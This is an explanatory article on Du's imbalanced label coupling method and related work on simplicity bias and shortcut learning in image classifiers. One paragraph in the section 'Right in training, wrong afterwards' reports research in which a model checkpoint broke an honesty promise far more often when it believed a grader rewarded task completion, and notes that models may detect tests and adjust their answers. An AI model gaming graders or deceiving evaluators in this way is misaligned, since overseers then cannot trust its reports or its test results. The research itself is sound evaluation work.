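# Imbalanced label coupling: testing whether neural networks decide hierarchically

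## What it means for a network to decide hierarchically

Imbalanced label coupling is a way of building training data so that a neural network's later mistakes show which parts of an input it uses. The method comes from Zhehang Du's *Neural Networks Are Implicit Decision Trees* (2023) and applies to classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list. Du used it to test whether a trained network reaches a label in steps, first using an easy feature of the input to narrow the options and then a harder feature to choose among those that remain.

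Du's main example uses two standard image collections, MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Du joined one digit and one photograph into each training image, and the label depended only on the photograph. Photographs of automobiles and cats always came with a 1, and those of dogs and trucks with a 2. After training, Du broke this pairing and tested the network on every combination. For a dog with a 1, the network output "cat" 99% of the time.

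When the image contained a 1, Du's network labelled most dogs as cats and most trucks as automobiles. Neither the photograph alone nor the digit alone explains these errors. A network that used only the photograph would have labelled the dogs correctly. A network that used only the digit would have treated dogs and trucks alike, because it could have learned only that a 1 goes with automobiles and cats. Both errors are needed for the argument, since a network that labelled every image with a 1 "cat" would also mislabel dogs as cats.

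### Scores, errors and trees

A neural network classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, passes them through successive layers of arithmetic, and outputs one score, called a logit, for each label. It predicts the label with the highest logit. If the dog with a 1 yields logits of 6 for cat, 4 for dog, 2 for automobile and −1 for truck, the prediction is "cat". The usual way to convert logits into probabilities is to raise the constant *e* to each one and divide each result by their total, which here gives cat about 87% and dog about 12%. Training adjusts the network's weights over many examples to give the correct label a higher probability.

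A confusion matrix counts predictions, with a row for each true label and a column for each predicted label, so correct predictions lie on the diagonal and each kind of mistake has its own cell. Overall accuracy would record the dog only as an error, while the confusion matrix also records which label the network gave it. The matrix does not record the scores, so it would look the same whether "dog" came a fairly close second, as in the invented example above, or was almost ruled out.

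In this example the photograph is the *fine feature*, the part of the input that determines the label. The digit is the *coarse feature*, because each digit occurs with only some of the labels in training. The names describe how the features relate to the labels, so a coarse feature can be harder for a network to learn than a fine one. A dog with a 2 is a *matched pair* because that combination occurred in training, and a dog with a 1 is a *mismatched pair* because it did not. The link between digit and label is a spurious correlation, a regularity that holds in the data at hand but that the task does not guarantee.

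Three simple rules make different predictions for images that contain a 1:

| Photograph | Photograph only | Digit only | Digit narrows, photograph chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | Automobile | Automobile or cat, whatever the photograph | Automobile |
| Cat | Cat | Automobile or cat, whatever the photograph | Cat |
| Dog | Dog | Automobile or cat, whatever the photograph | Cat |
| Truck | Truck | Automobile or cat, whatever the photograph | Automobile |

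The last column is a small decision tree, a procedure that reaches a label through a series of questions, with each answer determining the next question. Here the first question would be which digit is present. If the answer is 1, the next question is whether the photograph looks more like an automobile or a cat. Du drew a tree like this for the trained network and marked its branches with percentages from the network's predictions on test images. The tree therefore summarizes the network's outputs and doesn't show anything Du found inside the network.

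### An input-output rule and a process

Calling a network "hierarchical" can therefore be a claim about its input-output rule or about its process. The input-output rule is the complete record of which output goes with which input. It is hierarchical if the predictions look as if the network had used the digit to narrow the options and then the photograph to choose among them. The process is hierarchical if, somewhere in the network, one computation reduces four labels to two and a later computation selects one of the two.

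Du's example shows that the rule does not determine the process. A tree could instead ask first whether the photograph shows an animal or a vehicle. For an animal, a 1 then leads to "cat" and a 2 to "dog"; for a vehicle, a 1 leads to "automobile" and a 2 to "truck". This photograph-first tree gives the same output as the digit-first tree for all eight combinations of digit and photograph. A system that recognises both parts of the image and looks the pair up in a list of eight entries, with no narrowing at any point, also gives the same outputs, so a perfect confusion matrix would be consistent with all three.

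The network's design does not help to choose between them either. Du mainly used ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers, and fed it the digit and the photograph together at the first layer. Nothing in this design forces the network to process the digit before the photograph. If the computation does run in stages, training must have produced them.

Networks that perform equally well can differ internally. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to report whether a sequence had so far contained an odd or an even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the activity of some internal units with activity from a different input, and looked for the smallest set of units that would make the network give the other input's answer in more than 90% of cases. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen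 needed three, and one needed four.

The same variation appears in language models. He and colleagues trained a small model ten times, changing only the random starting point, to identify which of two people named in a sentence is the recipient. Every run reached between 91% and 99% accuracy, but the runs differed in how many attention heads, the components that move information between words, were needed to identify the recipient. One head was sufficient in two runs, while four runs needed two heads and three needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads.

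These results concern how many components carry an answer, not the order in which a network uses two features, so they are not evidence against staged processing in Du's networks. They do show that it is unsafe to infer equal mechanisms from equal outputs. The difficulty is practical rather than fundamental. In another of these constructions, no number of input-output trials could distinguish two systems whose outputs were identical at the moment of measurement, but recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

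Du makes both claims, with different degrees of confidence. The paper describes the networks' behaviour as similar to that of decision trees, then suggests that the networks "might predict through several implicit stages". *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du's revised version for a 2024 workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, uses firmer language. Its abstract states that trained networks "sequentially consider features of increasing complexity". Confusion matrices provide direct evidence about whether the networks behave like decision trees, but inferring a sequence inside the network requires a different kind of evidence.

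Behavioural tests are still useful. *Position* (2026) argues for them, proposing that they identify patterns worth explaining and that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations, investigates how the network produces those patterns. The paper compares this to the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which distinguish the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure.

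### Why ordinary test accuracy is not enough

The usual test cannot verify even the more modest claim, about the input-output rule. Developers normally split a dataset at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. Both parts then have the same correlations, so in Du's example every dog in the test set would be paired with a 2.

The consequence can be worked out exactly. Let $x$ be the photograph, $d$ the digit, and $g_y(x)$ the strength with which the photograph supports label $y$. Let $S(d)$ be the set of labels that occurred with digit $d$ in training. The *fine-only rule* ignores the digit, and the *coarse-first rule* considers only the labels in $S(d)$:

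$$\text{fine-only: } \hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} g_y(x) \qquad \text{coarse-first: } \hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in S(d)} g_y(x)$$

"Arg max" means the label with the highest value. In a matched pair, the true label always belongs to $S(d)$. If it has the highest value among all four labels, it also has the highest value among the two in $S(d)$, so the coarse-first rule is correct whenever the fine-only rule is. The fine-only rule would mistake a blurred dog that resembles a cat for a cat, but the coarse-first rule would answer correctly because the accompanying 2 excludes "cat". Ordinary test accuracy therefore cannot show that a network uses the digit, and may be higher when it does.

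*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network could have solved the task using shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers removed the link between location and shape, which showed that it had been relying on location. Geirhos and colleagues warn against the "same strategy assumption", the tacit belief that a system which performs like a human must also solve the problem like one.

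The difficulty also affects model selection. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that the validation data developers use to compare models often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. A model that depends on these correlations can therefore look good at every stage before deployment. The "Clever Hans" in the title was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums.

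The remedy is to test on data in which the correlation no longer holds. Du uses a *decoupled test set*, which contains every combination of coarse and fine values in equal numbers. Both features need to vary, because changing only one can leave the result ambiguous. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough* with models that estimate the speed of a falling droplet from video. If only the markings on the ruler in the picture change and the estimate stays the same, the model may be tracking the droplet and ignoring the ruler, or it may be giving a fixed number without using the video at all. They prove that identifying the influence of *n* inputs takes at least *n* independent changes when a system's output is a product of powers of its numerical inputs. An image classifier is not such a system, so the theorem does not apply directly to Du's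 networks, but the same ambiguity would arise if only the digit changed.

### Right in training, wrong afterwards

The distinction matters for evaluation because a network can be right throughout training for a reason that no longer holds later. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) examines models that infer a tumour's molecular traits, which tend to occur together, from tissue images. As the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* explains, a model meant to detect mutations in the gene BRAF may instead rely on signs of microsatellite instability, a different genetic abnormality that often accompanies them. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers assessed models within a single subgroup, such as only the tumours with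 that instability, because the overall accuracy had depended on a mixture of patients in which the two traits occurred together.

Natural datasets rarely permit such a clean separation. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of real and fake news in which all the real articles came from one news agency and the fake ones from other outlets. One classifier scored 0.9993 out of 1 on the collection's own test data. On an independent dataset, it and two simpler models performed close to chance at ranking true and false statements. But the independent dataset consists of short claims instead of full articles, so the change of format may explain part of the drop. In Du's test images only the pairing changes, which is the main advantage of an artificial dataset.

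The way a network fails can also be evidence of what it has learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent was trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end. The researchers counted these cases separately from those in which the agent died or got stuck, because only a competent run past the coin suggests that the agent had learned the goal of moving right. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies a similar check in other simulated environments by scoring agents on both the intended and unintended goals. The answer "cat" is similarly informative in Du's experiment, because a network that was merely confused by an unfamiliar combination would not be expected to favor that answer.

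For current language models, the two candidate explanations may be much harder to distinguish. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models do what their developers intend or what they expect an automated grader to reward. The two policies produce identical behaviour whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers trained copies of a model on synthetic documents that described the grader's preferences in opposite ways. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a run without safety training, broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers instilled these beliefs through training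 because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test and adjust its answer.

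## Earlier experiments in which every feature predicts the label

Du's method modifies an older design in which any one part of the input is enough to determine the label. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, also joined digits to photographs, but with only two labels. Every image with the first label showed a 0 above an automobile, and every image with the second showed a 1 above a truck. In this *one-to-one coupling*, each digit and each kind of photograph occurs with exactly one label, so a network can learn the task from the digits, the photographs or both.

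The researchers trained four convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier, on 50,000 of these images. All four (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) reached 100% accuracy, so accuracy could not show which half of the image they were using.

### Shuffling one feature at a time

Shah and colleagues tested this by randomising one feature at a time. They first replaced the digit in each test image with one drawn at random from the test data, and left the photograph and label unchanged. About half the images then had a digit that didn't match the label, so a network that used only digits would be right half the time, which is no better than guessing between two labels. A network that used only photographs would be as accurate as before. Next, they restored the digits and shuffled the photographs instead, which reverses both predictions. If accuracy falls to 0.5 when the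 digits are random but doesn't change when the photographs are, the network depends on the digit alone.

The networks behaved this way. The paper reports a score for how well the logits separate the two labels, which is 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for a random ordering. The four networks scored between 0.50 and 0.53 when the digits were shuffled, but all four still scored 1.00 when the photographs were shuffled. Changing the digits to 1 and 4, or the photographs to airplanes and ships, made no real difference.

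The researchers also compared the logits, because a network might use the photographs a little without changing its answer. Shuffling the photographs left the distribution of logits essentially unchanged. The photographs were not too hard to learn, since GoogLeNet reached 95.4% using the photographs alone.

*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a small vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and found the same result. The network's accuracy fell from 99.85% to 48.05% with random digits and stayed at 99.85% with random photographs. But the result depends on how the network is trained. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) modified the procedure to train networks in successive rounds, and found networks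 that do use the photographs. Networks from later rounds carried more information about the photograph in their middle layers than networks from early rounds.

### Simplicity as a number of cuts

Shah and colleagues interpreted their result as *simplicity bias*, the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple features when complex ones would also work. Earlier work had mostly left "simple" undefined, but Shah and colleagues defined a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone.

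The definition is easiest to apply when a feature is a single number. If all examples of one label lie below −0.1 and all examples of the other lie above 0.1, one cut separates them. If the labels alternate across five bands, which the paper calls a 5-slab, separating them takes four cuts, and seven bands take six. The researchers built artificial datasets from such features, typically one simple and 49 complex, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the simple feature and ignored the rest. One network did so even with 249 complex features. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

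In a more surprising case, the simple feature carried no information about the label for 10% of examples. Guessing is right on half of those, so a network using only this feature could reach at most 95% accuracy, while one using any of the 49 seven-band features could reach 100%. Six fully connected networks trained on 40,000 examples reached only 94.0% to 94.9% on test data, and their accuracy fell to about 50% when the simple feature was shuffled. The researchers had tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network and kept the best. Here simplicity bias lowered accuracy even on data of the same kind as the training set.

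This does not show that networks always prefer a simple feature to a more reliable one. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue that learners move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the amount of training data grows. The training algorithm can also matter. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared two standard algorithms for adjusting a network's weights, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, using digits and photographs in which the digit agreed with the label only 95% of the time. Networks trained with Adam learned more from the photographs. Adam had made no difference in Shah and colleagues' artificial datasets, where the simple feature was perfectly reliable.

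The features a network uses after training also depend on its initial weights. The researchers took a network that already relied on complex, seven-band features, mixed its weights in varying proportions with random ones, and trained the mixtures on data that also contained a simple feature. When at least half the mixture was random, the trained network used only the simple feature. When less was random, the network still relied somewhat on the complex features, but much less than before. Even the unmixed network began to use the simple feature as well.

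If no feature is simplest, the one a network uses appears to depend on chance. Networks trained on data containing only five-band features used different ones, depending on their random starting weights.

### What the reviewers objected to

NeurIPS accepted *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) and published the referees' comments. One referee objected that the paper used the word "explains" too freely, since experiments on toy data could not explain why networks fail on real data. Another pointed out that one can always construct a dataset on which a given bias does harm, so such a dataset is little evidence about natural ones. The same referee questioned the definition of simplicity, saying that the paper gave no way to measure it outside the artificial datasets and had not shown that digits are simpler than photographs.

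The researchers replied that they had modelled their artificial data on findings from real datasets, and promised to state that their results held for the datasets they had built. They described simplicity bias as only one contributor to poor robustness. They also reported that a linear model reached 99.9% accuracy on the digits alone and 68.9% on the photographs alone. This supports the ranking, although it is not a count of linear pieces.

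In response to the reply, the first referee lowered the paper's score by a point because the concern about overclaiming remained, and the second raised it by a point. NeurIPS's meta-review of the paper (2020), which summed up the referees' views, called the writing "overly bold" but recommended publication. It also noted a problem with a theorem that a network with one hidden layer will rely almost entirely on the simple feature. The proof assumed an input with more than $e^{6400}$ dimensions, even at an unrealistically high learning rate. Another question in the meta-review was whether the experiments depended on having many complex features and only one simple one. The published appendix addresses this with a dataset of just two features, which gave the same result: 0.51 with the simple feature shuffled and 1.00 with the complex one shuffled.

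The final paper presents several of its wider claims as conjectures, though one section heading still states that simplicity bias "leads to non-robustness". The objections count against those wider claims but not against the narrower finding that these networks ignored a feature they could have learned.

### Training on the diagonal of a grid

Two features and two labels give a rather coarse test. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, extended the design to more features and more labels. They called features "cues" and gave each cue the same number of values, $L$. Three colours and three shapes, for example, give a three-by-three grid of possible images. The training set contains only the diagonal, which pairs the first colour with the first shape, the second with the second, and the third with the third. The network is then tested on the whole grid.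 When shown the first colour with the second shape, it will answer 1 if it relies on colour and 2 if it relies on shape.

With $K$ cues, each cell of the grid is a list $c = (c_1, \dots, c_K)$ that gives the value of every cue. Let $x_c$ be a random image from cell $c$. The unbiased accuracy of a network $f$ for cue $k$ is how often its answer matches that cue, averaged over every cell of the grid:

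$$A_k = \frac{1}{L^K} \sum_{c} P\big(f(x_c) = c_k\big)$$

If a network always goes by colour, its accuracy is 1 for colour and $1/L$ for shape. For each colour, one of the $L$ shapes has the matching number, so the network's answer is also right for shape in $1/L$ of the cells. In the three-by-three grid, these are the three diagonal cells. A network that ignores shape completely therefore still has an accuracy of 33.3% for shape, which does not mean that it has learned a third of the task.

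The same counting shows why a network cannot score highly on two cues at once. An answer can match both cues only on the diagonal and at most one elsewhere, so the two accuracies add up to at most $1 + 1/L$.

This limit is 150% when $L$ is 2, as in the randomisation test on digits and photographs, where the vision transformer's scores of 99.85% and 48.05% add up to 147.9%. With only two labels, every answer to a mismatched pair agrees with either the digit or the photograph. A network that got all the matched pairs right and guessed on the rest would score about 75% on each test, and so would one that followed the digit on half the mismatched pairs and the photograph on the other half. With a third label, a network can give an answer that fits neither cue, which helps to distinguish guessing from a mixture of strategies.

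### Colour before shape, ethnicity before age

Scimeca and colleagues first applied the test to drawings of simple objects that varied in colour, scale, shape and orientation, with three values for each. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network called ResNet20 and a vision transformer, repeating each experiment with ten random starting points. Colour was the dominant cue every time, with an unbiased accuracy near 100%. For the fully connected network and the transformer, unbiased accuracy on the other three cues was 33.3%, as expected of a network that ignores them. ResNet20 also used scale, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. When the researchers left colour out of the cues, scale became dominant.

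They then used photographs of faces, with two categories each for ethnicity, gender and age. All three networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue dominated as colour had. None of these cues accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on the diagonal, which suggests that the networks also relied on some cue the researchers had not labelled. When the researchers left out ethnicity, the networks relied most on gender.

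The paper concludes that networks tend to rely on skin colour. The experiment does not fully support this, because it compared categories of ethnicity and did not vary skin colour by itself. Either way, the practical concern is that a network may learn to use a sensitive attribute when a legitimate one predicts the label equally well in the training data, and its accuracy on similar data will not reveal this.

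Networks can also use the less favoured cues. Scimeca and colleagues trained networks to rely on shape, scale or orientation by using the full grid, with labels that followed that cue. These networks also solve the diagonal task. But when the researchers altered the weights and trained again, the networks drifted towards colour as the alterations grew larger. The researchers attribute the ranking to the complexity of the cues.

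### Ten digits and ten kinds of photograph

A network can ignore a feature in its final answer and still keep some information about it. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, reran the digit-photograph experiment with ten labels, always pairing the same digit with the same class of photograph. They trained a ResNet-18, the network that Du mainly used, and then applied *last-layer retraining*, which keeps the network's internal features and fits only a new final classifier. They fitted this classifier on images that paired digits and photographs at random.

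The new classifier identified the digit about 99% of the time but the photograph at most about 45% of the time, compared with roughly 90% for a network trained on ordinary photographs. Guessing would give 10%, so some information about the photographs remained, although far less than the network could have learned.

Longer training made the photographs harder to recover, with accuracy on them falling by about eight percentage points between the 64th and 256th passes through the training data. The drop disappeared when Tsoy and Konstantinov allowed the new classifier to use weights roughly 50 times larger, so the network probably still held the information, but more faintly. The drop also disappeared when they let 5% of the training images break the pairing, though the network still favoured the digits.

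### When one feature settles the label

All these experiments show which feature a network relies on when any one of them is enough to predict the label. They cannot show how a network combines two features when the favoured one leaves the label undecided, because in a one-to-one coupling every feature determines the label. For example, once a network has identified the digit 0, only one label is possible.

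The set $S(d)$ of labels that go with digit $d$ has only one member here, so the coarse-first rule makes the same predictions as a rule that uses only the digit. A network that decides hierarchically and a network that ignores photographs would therefore both pass the randomisation test in the same way.

The mixed results are also ambiguous, because average accuracies can't show whether ResNet20 followed colour for some images and scale for others, or weighed several cues together for every image. Du started from the two-label experiment and tied each digit to several labels instead of one, so that a network that had used the digit would still need the photograph to finish the task.

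## How the training and test sets are built

The method needs two collections of labelled images, one for each feature. Du built the training and test sets from them as follows:

1. Choose the two collections, and decide which supplies the coarse feature and which the fine feature.
2. Give each coarse value a subset of the labels. Subsets do not overlap, and together they cover every label.
3. For each label, take images of that class from the fine collection. Join each one to a randomly chosen image of the coarse value whose subset contains the label, until the label has 5,000 training images.
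4. Label each combined image by its fine feature.
5. For the test set, drop the coupling and make 1,000 images of every combination of coarse and fine values.

"Imbalanced" here refers to the two features. Each coarse value goes with several labels, while each fine value goes with only one. In machine learning the word usually describes classes of unequal size, but these classes are all the same size.

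If $S(a)$ is the subset of labels for coarse value $a$, the two sets contain these pairs of coarse value and label:

$$\text{training: } \{(a, y) : y \in S(a)\} \qquad \text{test: } \{(a, y) : \text{every } a \text{ with every } y\}$$

These pairs form a grid with a row for each coarse value and a column for each label. Scimeca and colleagues trained on the diagonal of a similar grid, with one filled cell in each row and column. Du's training sets have several filled cells in each row but still only one in each column.

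### The main example in full

Digit 1 goes with automobiles and cats, and digit 2 with dogs and trucks. MNIST digits are 28 by 28 pixels and CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 by 32, so Du added a black border to the digits to make the sizes match. A colour photograph has three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Du added the digit as a fourth channel, so it hides no part of the photograph.

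The training set has 20,000 images, 5,000 for each of the four labels, and each digit appears in half of them. The test set has 8,000 images, 1,000 for each of the eight combinations of two digits and four kinds of photograph. Only four of these combinations appear in the training set.

CIFAR-10 has exactly 5,000 training photographs and 1,000 test photographs per class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*), so the training set can use each photograph once. This design also needs 10,000 1s and 10,000 2s, but MNIST has only 6,742 training images of a 1 and 5,958 of a 2 (Newman, Kilmer and Horesh, 2017, *Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions*), so some digits must appear in more than one training image.

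The digit carries half of the information about the label. Picking one of four equally likely labels takes two bits, or two yes-or-no answers. Once the digit is known, two equally likely labels remain, and picking one of them takes one more bit. With $H$ for uncertainty in bits, $Y$ for the label and $D$ for the digit, the information that the digit gives about the label is

$$I(Y; D) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid D) = \log_2 4 - \log_2 2 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

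The photograph carries both bits of the label, including the one in the digit, so a network that identified every photograph correctly would gain nothing from the digit. If four digits were instead coupled one-to-one with four labels, the digit would carry both bits. In the test set, each digit appears equally often with every label, so the digit carries no information about the label.

### What three rules predict

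The table gives the predictions of three rules for all eight combinations. The rule in the last column uses the digit to pick two labels and then chooses between them at random, without using the photograph.

| Digit | Photograph | In training? | Fine-only | Coarse-first | Coarse-first, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automobile | Yes | Automobile | Automobile | Automobile or cat |
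| 1 | Cat | Yes | Cat | Cat | Automobile or cat |
| 1 | Dog | No | Dog | Cat | Automobile or cat |
| 1 | Truck | No | Truck | Automobile | Automobile or cat |
| 2 | Automobile | No | Automobile | Truck | Dog or truck |
| 2 | Cat | No | Cat | Dog | Dog or truck |
| 2 | Dog | Yes | Dog | Dog | Dog or truck |
| 2 | Truck | Yes | Truck | Truck | Dog or truck |
| **Accuracy on the test set** | | | 100% | 50% | 25% |
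| **Accuracy on the training set** | | | 100% | 100% | 50% |

These ideal figures assume that the first two rules never misread a photograph. The coarse-first column also assumes that dogs look more like cats than like automobiles, and that trucks look more like automobiles than like cats. The accuracy in that column does not depend on this second assumption, because every answer from the digit's subset is wrong for a mismatched pair.

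Suppose the coarse value narrows $L$ labels to $m$. In a decoupled test set, the true label is among those $m$ in a fraction $m/L$ of cases, so a rule that then chooses perfectly has an accuracy of $m/L$, here 2/4. If it chooses at random, its accuracy is $m/L \times 1/m = 1/L$, the same as guessing among all the labels. The confusion matrix would still distinguish the two, because a pure guesser would answer "dog" for a quarter of the images that contain a 1, and the digit-based rule would never do so.

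The fine-only and coarse-first rules both fit the training set perfectly, so the training labels don't favour either one. The random-choice rule gets half the training images wrong, but this doesn't rule it out, because a large network might memorise the label of every training photograph and still choose at random on new ones. New matched pairs in the test set distinguish the coarse-first rule from random choice, because the coarse-first rule gets them right and random choice gets only half of them right.

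A rule that adds separate scores from the digit and the photograph can also produce the answers in the coarse-first column.

### Swapping the roles

In the main example, the digit is both the coarse feature and the simpler one. A network's answers could therefore follow the digit either because training favours whichever feature narrows down the labels or because it favours whichever feature is easier to learn.

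To separate these explanations, Du made the photograph the coarse feature and the digit the fine one. Automobiles were paired with the digits 1 and 2, cats with 7 and 9, and the label was the digit. Suppose the network is then given an automobile with a 7. If it starts with the coarse feature, it will narrow the label to 1 or 2 and answer incorrectly. If it starts with the digit, which is the simpler feature, it will answer 7 regardless of the photograph.

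| Design | Fine feature only | Coarse feature first | Simpler feature first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit coarse, photograph fine | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Photograph coarse, digit fine | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Both designs are needed to distinguish all three possibilities. The main example cannot separate the last two columns, and the swapped version cannot separate "simpler feature first" from "fine feature only".

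The swap also tests whether unfamiliar combinations alone cause errors. Half the test combinations are new to the network in both designs, so if unfamiliarity were enough, accuracy should fall in both.

The swapped version only roughly mirrors the main example, because it has four digits and two kinds of photograph instead of two digits and four kinds of photograph. It also needs 10,000 automobiles and 10,000 cats, twice as many of each as CIFAR-10's training set contains, so the photographs now have to repeat. The digits no longer repeat, because MNIST has more than 5,000 training images of each one.

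### Other pairs of features

Du applied the same procedure to several other features. One was a *patch*, a black image with a white square in one corner. All patches with the square in the same corner are identical, which makes them about as easy to learn as an image can be. In two other sets, the coarse feature was a change to the image itself. Du inverted the colours of some digits in one set, giving them a white background, and degraded the photographs in the other with noise, blur, fog or extra brightness.

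| Coarse feature | Fine feature | Coupling | Coarse-first accuracy ($m/L$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Digit | Upper left: 1, 2. Lower right: 7, 9 | 2/4 = 50% |
| Digit | Patch | 1: upper left, upper right. 2: lower left, lower right | 2/4 = 50% |
| Background colour | Digit | White: 0 to 4. Black: 5 to 9 | 5/10 = 50% |
| Image quality | Photograph | Two classes for each of the four kinds of damage, and two classes left clean | 2/10 = 20% |

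### Three features at once

The most elaborate design combines a patch, a digit and a photograph. In the training set, the upper-left patch appears with digits 1 and 2, and the lower-right patch with 5 and 9. Each digit appears with two classes of photograph: 1 with airplanes and automobiles, 2 with birds and cats, 5 with deer and dogs, and 9 with frogs and horses. The class of the photograph determines the label, so there are eight labels. The training set has 40,000 images, and the test set has 64,000, covering all 2 × 4 × 8 = 64 combinations of patch, digit and photograph class. The label has three bits of information. In training, the patch gives one of them, and the digit gives that bit and one more.

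Only eight of the 64 combinations occurred in training. A rule that was right on only those eight would have an accuracy of 12.5%, the same as guessing among eight labels. A coarse-first rule that narrows the labels at every level does better.

One test image might combine an upper-left patch, a 5 and a bird. The patch narrows the label to airplane, automobile, bird or cat, all of which appeared with a 1 or a 2 in training. The rule treats the 5 as whichever of those two digits it resembles more. If that is the 2, bird and cat remain, and the photograph correctly selects "bird", even though this combination never occurred in training. Each of the eight pairings of patch and digit leaves two labels, and the true label is one of them for two of the eight kinds of photograph. The rule is therefore right on 8 × 2 = 16 of the 64 combinations, or 25%.

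Overall accuracy cannot show whether a network used all three features. A rule that ignores the patch and starts with the digit also scores 25%, because each digit leaves two of the eight labels. A rule that uses the patch and the photograph but ignores the digit scores 50%. Predictions for individual combinations of features are more informative. For an upper-left patch with a 5, the three-level rule always predicts one of the patch's four labels, while the rule that starts with the digit predicts "deer" or "dog".

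### Training the networks

The training settings were the same for all these sets. Du used ResNet-18, changing only the first layer to match the number of input channels and the last layer to match the number of labels. Training ran for 150 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 128 images. For the 20,000 images in the main example, this meant about 23,500 weight updates.

Du updated the weights with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves them after each batch in the direction that reduces the error on that batch. Momentum was set to 0.9, so each step also includes 90% of the previous one. The learning rate, which controls the step size, started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of 10 after 50 epochs and again after 100. A weight decay of 0.0005 pulled the weights slightly towards zero throughout. Du measured the error with cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the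 correct label a low probability.

Du repeated these experiments on a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. It had ten hidden layers of 1,024 units each.

### Choices that can change the result

Four labels can be split into two pairs in three ways, so anyone building such a dataset has to choose which labels share a subset. In Du's split, each digit goes with one vehicle and one animal. The two are easy to tell apart from the photograph, and a dog shown with the wrong digit has an obvious wrong answer, the other animal. If one digit went with both vehicles and the other with both animals, a dog with the vehicles' digit would not look much like either option. The coarse-first rule would still be 50% accurate, but the errors would be harder to interpret.

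The choice of coarse values can matter just as much. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) used a similar coupling in computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds. In training, two breeds shared one pair of backgrounds and the other two shared another pair. In the test images, the two groups swapped backgrounds, so every image was a mismatched pair and the coarse-first rule would score zero. Three versions of the dataset kept the same groups of breeds and changed only the backgrounds. A standard ResNet-18, pretrained on a large general collection of photographs, scored 72.51% on the easiest version and 47.02% on the hardest. Lynch and colleagues give no theoretical reason for the difference.

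Coupling strength is the share of training images that obey the coupling. In Du's sets it is 100%. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) varied coupling strength in artificial data with two labels. A simple feature agreed with the label in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples, and a more complex feature always agreed with it. Raising $\lambda$ made little difference to how long a network took to learn the complex feature until $\lambda$ passed a threshold, after which the time rose steeply. Even at $\lambda = 0.99$, the network eventually learned the complex feature perfectly, given unlimited fresh data.

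Their analysis suggests why 100% is a special case. Once a network has learned the simple feature, the training signal for the complex one is multiplied by $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$. This is 0.36 at $\lambda = 0.9$, about 0.04 at 0.99, and zero at 1, where no example contradicts the simple feature. The formula does not apply directly to Du's sets, where the digit still leaves two possible labels, so the photograph keeps some training signal even under perfect coupling. But a result at 100% may not hold at 99%, which in the main example would mean only 200 mismatched images among 20,000.

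Papers should also report how the images are joined. Du stacked them as channels, so a unit in the first layer receives the digit and the photograph together. Shah and colleagues had placed the digit above the photograph, so the two don't overlap. That layout makes it easy to black out the digit and test the photograph alone, as *The Rich and the Simple* did, although no half-black images occurred in training.

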